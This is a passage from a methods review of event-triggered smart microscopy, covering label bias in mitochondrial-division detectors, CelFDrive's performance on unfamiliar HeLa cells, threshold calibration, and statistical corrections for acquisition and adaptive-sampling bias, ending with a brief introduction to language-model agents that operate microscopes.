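1. The old labels marked likely division sites in fluorescence images of mitochondria and DRP1. Software had computed them from the brightness of DRP1 and the curvature of the mitochondria, and people had corrected them by hand.
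2. The researchers filtered these labels by checking how much they fluctuated from frame to frame. They kept only those whose event probability consistently exceeded 36%.
3. They trained a network on the filtered labels to find constrictions in fluorescence images of mitochondria alone, without DRP1.
4. They ran this network on recordings that paired fluorescence with phase contrast, and it proposed possible division sites.
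5. People checked the proposals and kept those where the mitochondrion really divided.
6. The confirmed sites, together with the matching phase-contrast images, became the training data for the final network.

The manual check in step 5 is a good barrier against false labels. If the fluorescence network flags a constriction that later relaxes, a person can see that no division followed and reject it. At least two people checked every event used for training.

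Omissions are more likely to go uncorrected. Suppose the filter in step 2 removes brief constrictions because their scores fluctuate. Few of them then remain in the fluorescence network's training data, so the network may not propose similar ones in step 4 for someone to confirm in step 5. The final network is then trained mostly on longer constrictions. If the validation events come from the same process, brief constrictions are missing there too, and the network's measured recall will be too high. For example, if the labels cover 80% of all divisions and the network finds 40% of the labelled ones, it may be finding as few as 32% of the total.

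The researchers could recover some omissions by running early versions of the network on phase-contrast recordings, correcting its false alarms and misses, and adding the corrected events to the training data. This helps with any division that a person can recognise in phase contrast. Two checkers are less likely than one to overlook an event, though they may use the same criteria for what a division looks like.

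The paired recordings in step 4 also differ from the conditions of use. The recorded cells were exposed to fluorescence light, while the finished system monitors cells that have mostly been imaged in phase contrast. If the fluorescence light changed the shape or movement of the mitochondria, the network learned partly from disturbed cells. The later rounds of correction on phase-contrast recordings may have reduced this distribution shift.

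Contacts were simpler to label, because people marked them directly in phase contrast. They looked for a mitochondrion that changed shape against a round organelle and stayed with it for at least three frames, so the labels exclude shorter contacts. The labels show only that two organelles appeared to touch, and the researchers call these contacts "apparent".

### Small test sets and five training runs

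| Event | Training set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Organelle contacts | 111 (58 real, 53 not) | 29 (18 real, 11 not) |
| Mitochondrial divisions | 596 (319 real, 277 not) | 157 (86 real, 71 not) |

The captions to the performance plots in Stepp and colleagues' paper give smaller totals of 104 contact events and 665 division events, so the plotted scores may come from earlier versions of the sets.

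Recall measured on only 18 real contacts is very uncertain. If a network found 9 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 71%. If it found 43 of 86 divisions, the interval would be about 40% to 60%. More than half the events in both validation sets are real, a far higher share than in live imaging, so precision in use is probably lower than precision on these sets.

Training is partly random, so the researchers trained five networks for each design with the same settings and the same data split. At first the results varied considerably, but focal loss made them more consistently high. Because all five runs used the same split, the variation among them does not show how much the scores would change with other training and validation events.

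For each design, the researchers marked the network with the best F-beta score. If five networks are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Some of the differences between the networks were presumably real, but the best score probably still overstates that network's performance somewhat. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best scores and used missed validation events to fine-tune the networks further. After that, the validation set was no longer an independent test.

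The data were split by event, which does not by itself prevent two divisions from the same cell from being placed one in the training set and the other in the validation set. A network could then learn the folds of a particular cell during training and be validated on those same folds. A better test would use whole recordings from days not used for training or for choosing the threshold. Another laboratory would also need its own test because, as Balasubramanian and colleagues note, event detectors are sensitive both to the biological problem and to the microscope that produced their training data.

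### Are the missed divisions different?

Recall for divisions remained relatively low. Stepp and colleagues examined the missed validation events and found no evident bias; for example, missed divisions were not concentrated at the edge or the centre of the cell. They conclude that the recorded divisions are unbiased "in this regard", and acknowledge elsewhere that biases in a network can carry over into the data.

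The inspection is good evidence against a gross bias, such as a network that finds divisions only near the edge, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. Suppose the network found 34 of the 86 divisions and missed 52, and that 40% of those it tends to find lie near the edge, compared with 60% of those it tends to miss. A standard statistical test on groups of this size would miss the difference about half the time, and looking through the images without a formal count would probably miss it more often. For the 18 contacts, even a very large difference could be missed.

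A person can also compare only what is visible, and phase contrast does not show DRP1, the protein the biological question concerned. In 36 recorded divisions, the researchers found that DRP1 usually remained on the tips of both new mitochondria. If the network favours slow, tight constrictions and these carry more DRP1, this result may describe slow divisions better than fast ones.

Recordings with both fluorescence and phase contrast throughout could settle this. Researchers could run the network on the phase-contrast images, then compare the amount of DRP1 and the duration of constriction between the divisions it detected and those it missed. They would have to label the divisions independently of the network's proposals. Measuring any bias this way would let them correct for it statistically instead of leaving it unnoticed in the results.

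*Intelligent microscopy* warns that event-driven acquisition records each dataset differently, depending on what happens in the sample, so comparisons need careful randomisation and large datasets. If a drug made the cell membrane ruffle more, for example, the treated cells would set off more false triggers and receive more light, and some of the light damage could look like an effect of the drug. Randomly assigning cells to the drug would not remove the difference in light dose, because it arises after the assignment. The researchers would also have to compare the light doses, or give the untreated cells the same exposures at the same times.

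### Checking doubtful cases with a brief exposure

Stepp and colleagues propose a way to handle events that phase contrast shows poorly. When the network makes a low-confidence prediction, the microscope would briefly turn on fluorescence to take an image, and switch fully to fluorescence only if that image confirmed the event.

Suppose 100 doubtful predictions include 20 real divisions. Recording all 100 in full, at 20 images each, would take 2,000 fluorescence images. Taking one confirming image for each prediction, then recording only the real divisions in full, would take 500. Because a false alarm would use one image instead of 20, the researchers could also lower the threshold for taking a confirming image and catch some of the divisions they now miss.

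This check should work well against membrane folds, since a fold does not appear in an image of fluorescent mitochondria. It would be less reliable at telling a constriction that will divide from one that will relax, because DRP1 gathers at both. The controller would also need to keep a record of the places it had already rejected, or a persistent fold could prompt a new check every second and expose the cell to fluorescence excitation almost as continuously as before. Divisions that score close to zero would still be missed because they would not prompt a check.

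## CelFDrive: a cell detector moved to cells it was not trained on

A laboratory that adopts someone else's detector usually has different cells, a different dye or a different microscope. The resulting difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift, and it may make a detector perform badly even if it did well in its original tests. Brooks and colleagues tested CelFDrive, which they published in November 2026, on the kind of cells it was trained on and then, without retraining it, on other kinds.

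CelFDrive was built for filming the start of division in RPE-1 cells, a human retinal cell line, on a lattice light-sheet microscope. The microscope illuminates a cell with a thin sheet of light and can film it in three dimensions for tens of minutes. But its field of view is only about 100 micrometres long and 5 to 10 micrometres wide, so another system has to find the right cell.

The microscope surveys the sample at low magnification in six images, which together cover about 1.7 by 1.65 millimetres and show DNA stained with a far-red dye. The images go to YOLO11x, a neural network that draws a box around each object it detects and gives the box a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The classes are six stages of cell division: prophase, early prometaphase, prometaphase, metaphase, anaphase and telophase. In the fully automatic mode, the software selects the highest-scoring prophase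 cell, moves the sample to centre that cell and starts the high-resolution recording.

Prophase cells are hard to find because only about 0.3% of the cells on a coverslip are in prophase at any moment, and early in prophase their DNA looks much like that of a cell that isn't dividing.

### Where the experts put the boundaries

Cell division is continuous, so deciding where one stage ends and the next begins takes some judgement. To make this easier, Brooks and colleagues had annotators label films instead of isolated images. An annotator starts at telophase, when the two sets of chromosomes are easy to see, and follows the cell backwards to the start of division. The software then puts the frames in chronological order, and the annotator picks the first one that shows each stage. Three experts labelled 35,442 instances of dividing cells this way, where an instance is one cell in one frame.

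The researchers compared the experts' choices for six stages in each of 378 filmed cells. All three experts picked the same frame in 32.9% of the comparisons, and at least two did in 81.6%. The researchers set each boundary by majority vote, or by an average in the nearly one in five cases with no majority. Most frames were two or three minutes apart, so a one-frame disagreement is short, but prophase itself lasts only a few minutes.

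The detector has a harder task than the experts because it processes only one frame at a time. Disagreement over labels can also lower its confidence scores without causing it to predict the wrong stage. If two nearly identical nuclei are labeled "prophase" in one film and left unlabeled in another, the network will tend to give both a middling score, and a high threshold will then discard them.

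### Keeping every frame of a cell on one side

If the researchers had split their images at random between training and testing, then for nearly every test image, a training image would have shown the same cell a few minutes earlier or later. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes the same problem with wildlife cameras, where one passing animal triggers a burst of almost identical frames.

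Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, give a formula for how common such overlaps are. If $k$ images come from one source and a random share $q$ of all images stays out of training, the chance that a held-out image has at least one relative in the training set is

$$1 - q^{\,k-1}$$

Brooks and colleagues kept about 20% of their images out of training ($q = 0.2$). If the split were random, a held-out image of a cell filmed in three frames would have a 96% chance of showing the same cell as at least one training image. For a cell filmed in twenty frames, this overlap would be practically certain.

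Splitting a dataset by cell instead of by source image can raise the score by a little or a lot. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on two public collections of cervical cells cut from larger microscope images. Splitting by cell raised accuracy from 96.18% to 97.14% on one collection and from 78.40% to 90.48% on the other, where the source was a whole slide. In a controlled experiment on the first collection, they held the number of training cells and source images fixed and swapped in cells from the same source images as the test cells, which raised accuracy by 1.73 percentage points. The gain was about as large for test cells that shared no pixels with any training cell, so the networks were benefiting from something about the source image as a whole, probably its colour and staining.

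Brooks and colleagues split the data into training, validation and test sets by whole acquisition, or by whole dish position for the 40× images, so every frame of a cell stayed in one set. Positions filmed on the same day could still end up in different sets, and these may share a batch of dye or a lamp setting. The cervical-cell results suggest that this overlap could inflate the score somewhat.

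Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, argue that the unit held out from training should match whatever will be new when the model is used. A laboratory that prepares fresh RPE-1 coverslips every week would therefore hold out all the data from one day, while one that switches to another cell line would hold out an entire cell line.

For the same reason, the test set is effectively smaller than its 4,440 labelled instances. A division lasts about an hour, so a cell filmed from start to finish contributes 20 or 30 instances, and the test set may contain only 150 to 220 different cells.

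### Ten targets from twenty-four

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.70 from the validation data, because higher values lowered recall a lot and raised precision only a little. They then applied it unchanged to the test set, which they had not used for any earlier choice. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the scores of the hybrid system's networks, whose designers used the same validation events for tuning and scoring.

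Of the detector's 2,752 detections, 2,409 were dividing cells assigned the correct stage, a precision of 0.875. Recall was 0.543. Of the 343 wrong detections, 193 were dividing cells assigned the wrong stage and 150 matched no labelled cell. Ignoring stage errors would raise precision to about 0.95 but recall only to 0.59. For most of the missed cells, the detector produced no detection above the threshold.

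Recall was best for anaphase, at 0.779, when the chromosomes are visibly moving apart. For prophase it was 0.402, and for early prometaphase 0.417.

Brooks and colleagues use this to estimate how many cells the detector would find in an experiment. A typical survey contains about 2,400 cells, of which 3%, or 72, are dividing. About a third of those, or 24, are in prophase or early prometaphase, and the detector should find about ten. This is plenty for a microscope that films one cell at a time. If the experiment can use only prophase cells, which are 0.3% of the population, a survey contains about seven and the detector would find about three.

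The precision does not seem to come from a test set unusually rich in events either. If the software cuts a survey into tiles the way the researchers cut their training images, it gets 36 tiles with about two dividing cells in each, while the test images from the same objective have 1.3 labelled cells per tile.

### The HeLa test

For the external test, Brooks and colleagues used public recordings of HeLa cells, a human cancer line. These cells are marked by a red fluorescent protein attached to a histone, one of the proteins that package DNA, rather than by the far-red dye. They labelled 1,973 instances of dividing cells in 206 frames and ran the detector at a threshold of 0.50. Precision was 0.677 and recall was 0.255. Recall was less than half its value on RPE-1 cells, even though the threshold was lower.

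Much of the loss probably came from the nuclei looking smaller than in any of the original training images. The software shrinks every input to 640 pixels across. After resizing, each pixel covered 0.24 to 0.45 micrometres of the sample in those training images, but 0.70 micrometres in the HeLa frames, which started at 1,392 pixels wide.

The researchers then divided each frame into overlapping 640-pixel tiles, ran the detector on each tile and merged the results. This brought the scale back to 0.32 micrometres per pixel, within the training range. Recall doubled to 0.522, while precision fell to 0.589.

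| Stage | RPE-1 recall, threshold 0.70 | HeLa recall, whole frame, threshold 0.50 | HeLa recall, tiled, threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophase | 0.402 | 0.055 | 0.344 |
| Prometaphase | 0.331 | 0.114 | 0.428 |
| Metaphase | 0.566 | 0.269 | 0.666 |
| Telophase | 0.560 | 0.140 | 0.385 |
| All six stages | 0.543 | 0.255 | 0.522 |

Tiling added about 530 correct detections and 480 wrong ones. Many of the wrong ones were dividing cells assigned to the wrong stage. When the researchers ignored the stage, tiling raised recall from 0.330 to 0.711.

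They also trained a control model on the same data without augmentation, the random changes made to training images to add variety. The main model's augmentation flipped images, changed their brightness and resized them by up to half. Without it, recall on whole HeLa frames fell from 0.330 to 0.019, again ignoring the stage. With tiling, recall fell only from 0.711 to 0.546. This fits the explanation based on size, because random resizing added small nuclei to the main model's training images that were missing from the control model's. But the researchers turned off all the augmentation at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of resizing from that of brightness.

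The HeLa frames all come from one position in one recording of about 16 hours, so they are a single sample of unfamiliar cells. Brooks and colleagues also used these frames to compare whole frames with tiles, and 0.50 with 0.70. The tiled scores therefore partly reflect tuning and might be lower on a second HeLa recording. Brooks and colleagues had earlier written that CelFDrive's model can be applied to most DNA-stained images of dividing cells. The HeLa test supports the weaker claim that, with tiling, the model can find most dividing cells in one unfamiliar recording but often gets their stage wrong.

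### Setting a threshold for a new sample

A threshold of 0.70 is useful only if a score of 0.70 means roughly the same thing in every sample. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors, calls a detector calibrated when its scores match its chance of being right, so that about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are correct. Calibration often fails when the images change.

If every score drops, a lower threshold solves the problem as long as correct detections still score higher than wrong ones, but no threshold can separate them once wrong detections score as high. On the HeLa cells, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 recovered many dividing cells, so the scores of some correct detections had dropped. But precision was hardly any better at 0.70 than at 0.50, so many of the wrong detections must have had high scores too. A user can't get back to a precision of 0.875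 on these cells just by raising the threshold.

Thresholds can transfer badly even when the change is less obvious. *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026), a materials-science study, used a related YOLO detector to count crystal defects. On the validation images, the F-score barely changed for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.7, so there was no reason to move from the usual 0.25. In use, lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.025 raised counting accuracy from 90.8% to 99.3%, and precision stayed above 96%.

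*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) measured the loss on chest X-rays using balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of sick and healthy cases classified correctly. Choosing the threshold on validation images improved balanced accuracy by 0.090 over the default of 0.5. Choosing it on the test images added another 0.083. This is not a valid way to evaluate a model, but it shows how much improvement was possible, and tuning on validation images captured only about half of it.

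One remedy is to label a few of the new images and use them to choose a new threshold. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) describes this procedure for eye photographs. The researchers label a random 10% of the new images, choose the threshold on those images by the same rule as before, and measure performance on the other 90%. They do not change the network.

A random 10% of frames from a time-lapse film would bring back the overlap problem, because the same cells would appear in both the 10% and the 90%. It would be better to choose the threshold on some coverslips and test it on others prepared on different days.

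The number of coverslips matters more than the number of cells. In *PathoSafe*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to guarantee an upper limit on a malaria detector's error risk. Treating every cell as independent gave a limit of 0.054, but it held in only 20% of cases when they redivided the data by slide. Treating the slide as the unit gave a limit of 0.266, which was valid but much less useful.

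Most biologists do not need a formal guarantee to collect a dozen good films. A rough threshold from two or three labelled coverslips may be enough, provided someone checks the recordings. CelFDrive lets users set a separate threshold for each stage, which should help when a new sample affects some stages more than others.

### Cells caught too late and cells that never divided

A correctly detected cell can still be a poor target. When CelFDrive picked a cell too late in prophase, Brooks and colleagues missed the movement of NDC80, a protein that gathers on the kinetochores, the structures the cell uses to pull its chromosomes apart.

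The scoring may make such late picks more common. Cells in early prophase look like cells that are not dividing, so the highest-scoring cells are probably those furthest along. Both the high threshold and the rule of picking the top-scoring cell favour them. The researchers could check this with their labelled films by comparing each cell's score with the time left until its nuclear envelope, the membrane around the nucleus, breaks down.

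In the mode where a person approves each target, the user at first checked only NDC80 levels, and some of the approved cells never divided. Brooks and colleagues suspect that light damage had activated the G2 checkpoint, which stops damaged cells from entering division. This is plausible, since light delayed division in the hamster cells that Del Rosario and colleagues tested. But some of these cells may never have been in prophase.

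To distinguish between the two explanations, the microscope could film a random half of the approved cells and take only occasional survey images of the rest. If the unfilmed cells divided more often, the light used for filming would explain the difference. If both groups failed equally often, the selection or the cells' earlier exposure to light would explain the failures.

The researchers then had the user check the nuclear envelope as well. In the run with nine candidates, three had the expected level of NDC80. Two of these already had envelopes well into breaking down, so the user filmed the third. With this mode the team collected nine good films in three days, which had previously taken nine days.

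The approval step has a drawback because it exposes cells to extra light. Before the user decides, the microscope takes high-resolution images of every candidate in two colours, including the cell that the user goes on to film.

The user's criteria can also influence the result. In all nine films, NDC80 reached the kinetochores before another protein, NUP107, by 59 seconds on average. NUP107 moves there as the envelope breaks down, and the user had picked cells with the expected NDC80 level and a mostly intact envelope. The user would probably have rejected a cell whose envelope broke down before NDC80 arrived. Earlier work on fixed HeLa cells suggests that NDC80 helps recruit NUP107, so the order is probably right. But films of cells chosen from the DNA image alone would be a fairer test.

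### Speed and correctness

Brooks and colleagues report that CelFDrive nominates a prophase cell 37.8 times as fast as an expert. The expert took 4.89 minutes on average over 26 searches. The software took 7.8 seconds, including 3.4 seconds for the survey images and the rest for processing. Saving the images with detection boxes drawn on them, so someone can review the choices later, added 0.7 seconds.

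The timing test measured how long the expert or the software took to pick a cell, whether or not the cell later divided. Of the expert's 26 cells, 17 (65%) divided, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 81%. The test doesn't report what share of the software's cells divided. The software's precision on the test set can't replace that figure, because it measures agreement with the experts' labels, and a cell can look like prophase to everyone and still not divide.

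The missing figure matters because the software could lose its speed advantage if too few of its cells divide. If each recording lasts 12 minutes, about as long as the film from the nine-candidate run, the expert spends about 17 minutes per attempt and 26 minutes per film of a dividing cell, while the software spends just over 12 minutes per attempt. If 65% of the software's cells divide, the same share as for the expert, it needs about 19 minutes per film of a dividing cell and is 1.4 times as fast as the expert. If fewer than about 47% divide, it is slower.

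In a fair comparison, the expert and the software would take turns choosing cells, in random order, on the same coverslips and with the same recording settings. Someone who did not know who had chosen each cell would then judge whether it divided and whether the film showed NDC80 arriving. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 65% to 45% in the share of cells that divide, the researchers would need nearly 100 cells chosen by each, and more if cells on the same coverslip tend to behave alike. At 12 minutes per recording, that is about 20 hours of filming for each, plus about eight hours of searching by the expert. The team has already collected 178 films in the approval mode for another experiment, so it could feasibly run a test of this size.

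## A radiation dose study: correcting for which cells were imaged

In *Large-scale in vitro microdosimetry via live cell microscopy imaging*, Bastiaannet, Liatsou and colleagues (2023) found that the cells they had recorded did not represent the whole dish, a problem called acquisition bias, and corrected for it. A person had chosen which parts of the dish to image, but the same kind of correction can be applied when a controller chooses.

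The study concerned a cancer treatment in which antibodies carry radioactive atoms to tumour cells. The atoms emit alpha particles, which cause dense DNA damage but travel only 50 to 100 micrometres, a few cell diameters. A cell therefore receives radiation from antibodies on it, inside it and on its near neighbours. The neighbours' contribution depends on how closely the cells are packed, so cells from unusually crowded or sparse areas would give the wrong average dose.

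The researchers imaged 567 live mouse breast cancer cells at high resolution and simulated the dose to each nucleus. They also made automated overview scans of 10.9 square millimetres, containing about 12,000 cells, and measured the distances between nuclei. The distances in the high-resolution images had a clearly different distribution. An optimiser then gave each of the 567 cells a weight, chosen so that the weighted distribution closely matched the one from the overview scans. The average dose became

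$$\bar{D} = \frac{\sum_j c_j D_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where $D_j$ is the expected dose to cell $j$ and $c_j$ is its weight. The researchers used the same weights to predict what share of the cells would survive.

It is unknown how much difference this made, because Bastiaannet and colleagues report only corrected doses and show the skew in a histogram without quantifying it. The twofold difference they report in the dose from neighbours is between the measured cells and a simplified model of evenly spaced spheres, not between results before and after correction.

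The weights correct only for crowding. If the person at the microscope preferred large or flat cells, the weights correct for that preference only to the extent that those traits correlate with crowding. If all 567 weights could vary freely, many different sets would match the histogram equally well but could give different average doses.

### Weighting by the chance of being recorded

If a cell's probability of being recorded is known, its weight is one divided by that probability, so a recorded cell that had a one in four chance counts as four cells. This method is called inverse-probability weighting, and *Introduction to computational causal inference using reproducible Stata, R, and Python code* traces it to an estimator that Horvitz and Thompson devised for surveys.

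Suppose 1,000 cells divide in a dish. Of these, 800 are dim and take 60 minutes, and 200 are bright and take 40. The controller has a recall of 0.3 for dim cells and 0.9 for bright ones.

| | Dim cells | Bright cells | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dividing cells | 800 | 200 | 56 minutes |
| Recorded cells | 240 | 180 | 51.4 minutes |
| Recorded cells, weighted | 240 ÷ 0.3 = 800 | 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200 | 56 minutes |

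Suppose a drug makes the dim cells easier to detect, so that recall is 0.9 for both groups, and changes nothing else. The mean division time for treated cells is then 56 minutes. Without weighting, the drug appears to lengthen division by 4.6 minutes, even though every trigger was correct and every measured duration was accurate.

The size of the error follows from a short formula. If $r$ is a cell's probability of being recorded and $y$ is its duration, then

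$$\text{measured mean} - \text{true mean} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, y)}{\bar{r}}$$

In the example, the covariance is −1.92 and the average recall is 0.42, which gives an error of −4.6 minutes. Low recall by itself does not bias the mean. Recalls of 0.1 and 0.3 would give the same error as 0.3 and 0.9, and equal recalls would give none. Researchers therefore cannot detect the problem from overall recall and need to measure recall separately for each group. For example, Brooks and colleagues' detector had more than twice as high a recall for anaphase as for prometaphase, so a raw count of its detections would make anaphase look too common.

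The recall estimates do not have to be very precise. With 30 hand-labelled dim cells, the standard error on a recall of 0.3 is about 0.08. An estimate of 0.4 would give a weighted mean of 55.0 minutes, and an estimate of 0.2 would give 57.1. Both are much closer to 56 than the unweighted mean is. But each group needs its own estimates. Applying the untreated cells' weights to the treated cells would give 58.5 minutes, and the drug would still appear to lengthen division by 2.5 minutes.

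Weighting fails if some group has zero recall. If the controller never records dim cells, the measured mean is 40 minutes, and weighting can't correct it because there are no dim-cell recordings to weight. Very low recall is nearly as bad. At a recall of 0.01, the controller would record about eight dim cells, each with a weight of 100, and those eight would carry 80% of the total weight. By a standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the 188 recordings would be equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* describes trimming and truncation, which remove or cap extreme weights. They make the estimate steadier but can bring back some of the bias.

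### A bias that changed with the treatment

In *A Time-Series Method for Automated Measurement*, Sigoillot, Huckins and colleagues (2011) measured a bias much like the one in the example. Their software tracks the nuclei of HeLa cells through a film and times each division. Here the selection happened after imaging, when the software discarded nuclei that left the frame or crossed one another. It analysed about a third of the divisions in a 48-hour film.

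The discarded cells were still in the film, so a person could time their divisions by hand. They took 77.2 minutes on average to divide, compared with 65.9 minutes for the tracked cells. Some dividing cells had moved on top of their neighbours, which made them hard to track, and these cells also divided more slowly.

Two of Sigoillot and colleagues' own experiments cast doubt on their claim that the software still measures the effects of treatments accurately because tracked and untracked cells respond alike. In one, they depleted HeLa cells of MAD2 or BubR1, proteins that hold up division until the chromosomes are ready. For control cells, the software gave a mean division time of 55.4 minutes, compared with 63.3 by hand count. Depleted cells took 23 to 28 minutes, and the software did not underestimate this time, probably because these cells stayed better attached to the dish. It therefore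 understated the effect of the depletion, a reduction of 35 to 40 minutes, by about 8 minutes.

In the other experiment, the drug nocodazole slowed division in lung cancer cells. The software correctly gave 30 minutes for the control cells, but 34.8 for the treated cells, where the hand count gave 37.8. It detected both effects, so it would work well for finding drugs that alter division, but it is less suitable for measuring the size of the effects.

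A hand check can miss this bias if it covers only the cells the software kept. Sigoillot and colleagues note that another group had validated similar software this way. For an event-triggered microscope, the equivalent mistake would be to check only the triggered recordings.

The length of a recording can also affect which cells are included. *A lineage tree-based hidden Markov model quantifies cellular heterogeneity and plasticity* points out that excluding cells filmed for only part of their lives removes mainly the long-lived ones. Similarly, if a triggered recording stops after an hour, discarding unfinished divisions removes mainly the slow ones.

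### When earlier results decide the next measurement

Some controllers use earlier results to choose what to measure next. For example, a microscope might return most often to the wells where it has recorded the most dividing cells. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that under two fairly natural conditions, this biases the simple average for every option downward or, at best, leaves it unbiased. First, a higher average so far for an option must never make the controller less likely to choose it. Second, when the controller passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it chooses.

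Their smallest example has two options and three measurements. Suppose the options are two doses of a drug, and each dose stops division in half the cells. The controller tests one cell at each dose, then tests a third cell at whichever dose did better, choosing dose 1 if they tie. For dose 1, there are three possibilities:

- The first cell responds (probability 1/2). Dose 1 gets a second cell, and its expected average is 0.75.
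- Neither dose's first cell responds (probability 1/4). Dose 1 gets a second cell, and its expected average is 0.25.
- Only dose 2's cell responds (probability 1/4). Dose 1 gets no second cell, and its average stays at 0.

The overall expected average is 0.4375, below the true rate of 0.5, because more data tend to pull a high early estimate back towards the true rate, while a low one may never get any more data. This underestimation can occur in the same experiment as the "winner's curse", in which the best-looking option is usually overestimated, because the best-looking option varies from run to run.

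The bias can persist. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, analysed controllers that give a bonus to options they have tested less. When two options are equally good and better than the rest, the bias in their averages is comparable to the standard error. According to their formula for a common rule of this kind, going from 100 to 10,000 measurements reduces the ratio of bias to standard error by only about 30%. When one option is clearly best, the bias in its average is much smaller.

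Researchers who design such experiments often do not check for this. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies in health research. Among the studies where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 numerically evaluated the chance of detecting an effect, but only 8 of 35 numerically evaluated bias in the estimated effect.

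Choosing some measurements at random reduces the bias in a simple average, but does not remove it in a small experiment. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with five options and 40 measurements, the bias was −0.37 standard deviations when the controller always chose the option with the best average so far, and −0.27 when it made one choice in ten at random. Random choice also gives every option a known, nonzero probability of being chosen, which inverse-probability weighting requires.

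In these simulations, weighting raised the mean squared error to 2.4 to 4 times that of the simple average. Another method was to take two measurements each time, using one to guide the controller and the other only for the estimate. This removes the bias but leaves half the data out of the estimate. The best method overall added random noise to each choice and then modelled the selection rule. It removed at least 82% of the bias and reduced the mean squared error. All of these methods must be built into the experiment before it starts.

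### Can a smart microscope sample better than a person?

Müller and colleagues argue that it could. They say biologists now sample variation sparsely and somewhat arbitrarily, limited by what they can reach. They propose coupling the microscope to a model of the variation seen so far, so that it would skip near-duplicates and look for rare or extreme forms. Hand-picking is a biased baseline. It skewed the distances between cells in the radiation study, and *The Cost of Accessibility* warns that hand-picked fields of view in pathology can miss small clusters of cancer cells.

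A microscope programmed to find rare cell forms will overrepresent them. Its images may cover the full range of variation and still misrepresent how common each form is. Weighting the images could correct this, but only if the selection probabilities are known. A rule that always picks the highest-scoring cell gives every other cell a probability of zero at that moment. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that a model may favour states it has already explored, and that the problem gets worse as the feedback loop tightens.

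Researchers can sometimes correct for how cells were selected without knowing the selection probabilities. Bastiaannet and colleagues did not know how likely the person was to choose each field, but they knew from the overview scans what the distribution of distances should be. An event-triggered microscope already takes surveillance images of the whole field, so researchers could match its recordings to the population in the same way, but only for traits visible in those images.

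A more dependable solution is to have the software choose at random with known, unequal probabilities. Pathologists already count rare cells this way. *The Automatic Proportionator Estimator Is Highly Efficient* (Boyce and Gundersen, 2018) describes software that divides scanned tissue into tiles and samples each tile with a probability proportional to the amount of stain in it. In the paper's worked example, a person counts two cells in a tile with a sampling probability of 0.0496, so the tile adds 2 ÷ 0.0496 = 40.3 cells to the estimated total. In mouse vertebrae, a person had to examine only 180 of about 1,900 tiles per animal. Uneven staining makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, but cells that the stain misses completely do bias it, because the software never samples a tile with no stain.

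*Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle using an AI model, whose predictions determine the probability that each item is sent to a person for labeling. The estimated total stays unbiased even when the model is imperfect. *Active Testing* (2021) applies the principle to measuring a model's error rate. Researchers could use this method to choose which surveillance frames to label when measuring a controller's recall.

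### Reserving a random share of the recordings

In the example of dim and bright cells, suppose the microscope records every cell that scores above the threshold and a random 10% of those below it. The threshold misses 560 dim and 20 bright dividing cells, so the random sample adds about 56 dim and 2 bright ones, each with a weight of 10. The 420 triggered recordings each have a weight of 1. The weighted mean is 56 minutes, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the recall of either group or suspecting that brightness matters.

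Alvelid and colleagues also imaged random control sites with MINFLUX, but these sites could not serve this purpose because the software excluded areas where the labelled protein was bright and an event was likely.

The drawback is that this requires many extra recordings, because most cells below the threshold are not dividing. If one in ten is dividing, the microscope has to make 580 random recordings to film 58 divisions, which more than doubles the number of cells exposed to the more damaging light. The large weights also add noise, so the 478 filmed divisions give about as much precision as 160 equally weighted ones.

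Researchers could reduce the imaging time needed by making the random recordings shorter, as long as they still capture the whole division, or by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. They could also exclude cells with very low scores, but any dividing cells among them would then have no chance of being recorded. Under any of these schemes, the decision log has to include each cell's selection probability at the time, because changing the threshold during the run changes the weights.

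The extra light is easiest to justify when an experiment compares durations between treatments, because a change in recall can then look like a drug effect.

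## Language-model agents at the microscope: what benchmark scores predict

The controllers described so far each do one job, such as finding dividing cells, so researchers can measure their error rates. A language model can use a microscope for many jobs, from centring a sample to counting its defects. Nobody can test every job in advance, so a laboratory needs to know whether good scores on some jobs predict good performance on others.

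A language model can't move a microscope by itself. It needs a program that passes its requests to a set of tools, which are small pieces of software that each do one thing, such as moving the stage or taking an image. The model and this program together are called an agent. A typical task runs as follows:

1. A researcher types a request, such as centring the sample and choosing an exposure time.
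2. The model reads the request and a description of each tool, then writes a tool call, which names a tool and its settings.
3. The program runs the tool, and the instrument acts.
4. The result goes back to the model as text or as an image.
5. The model writes the next tool call or reports that it has finished.

Agents differ in how much information they receive at step 4. *TEM Agent* (2025) describes an electron microscope agent with a tool that returns only text, including the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the image's brightness. Two very different images can share all three figures. The agent in *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (2026) can receive the images themselves, and the work in *Experiment automation agents* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that reads both images and text.

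Step 2 can go wrong even when every tool works. *TEM Agent* reports that the model interpreted words such as "tilt" and "rotation" inconsistently. In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026), the control software passed all 120 of its own tests, but a small language model using it failed 3 of 15 microscopy tasks because it put steps in the wrong order. The tasks ran on a simulator, so the mistakes did no damage.

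### Predicting which agents will pass

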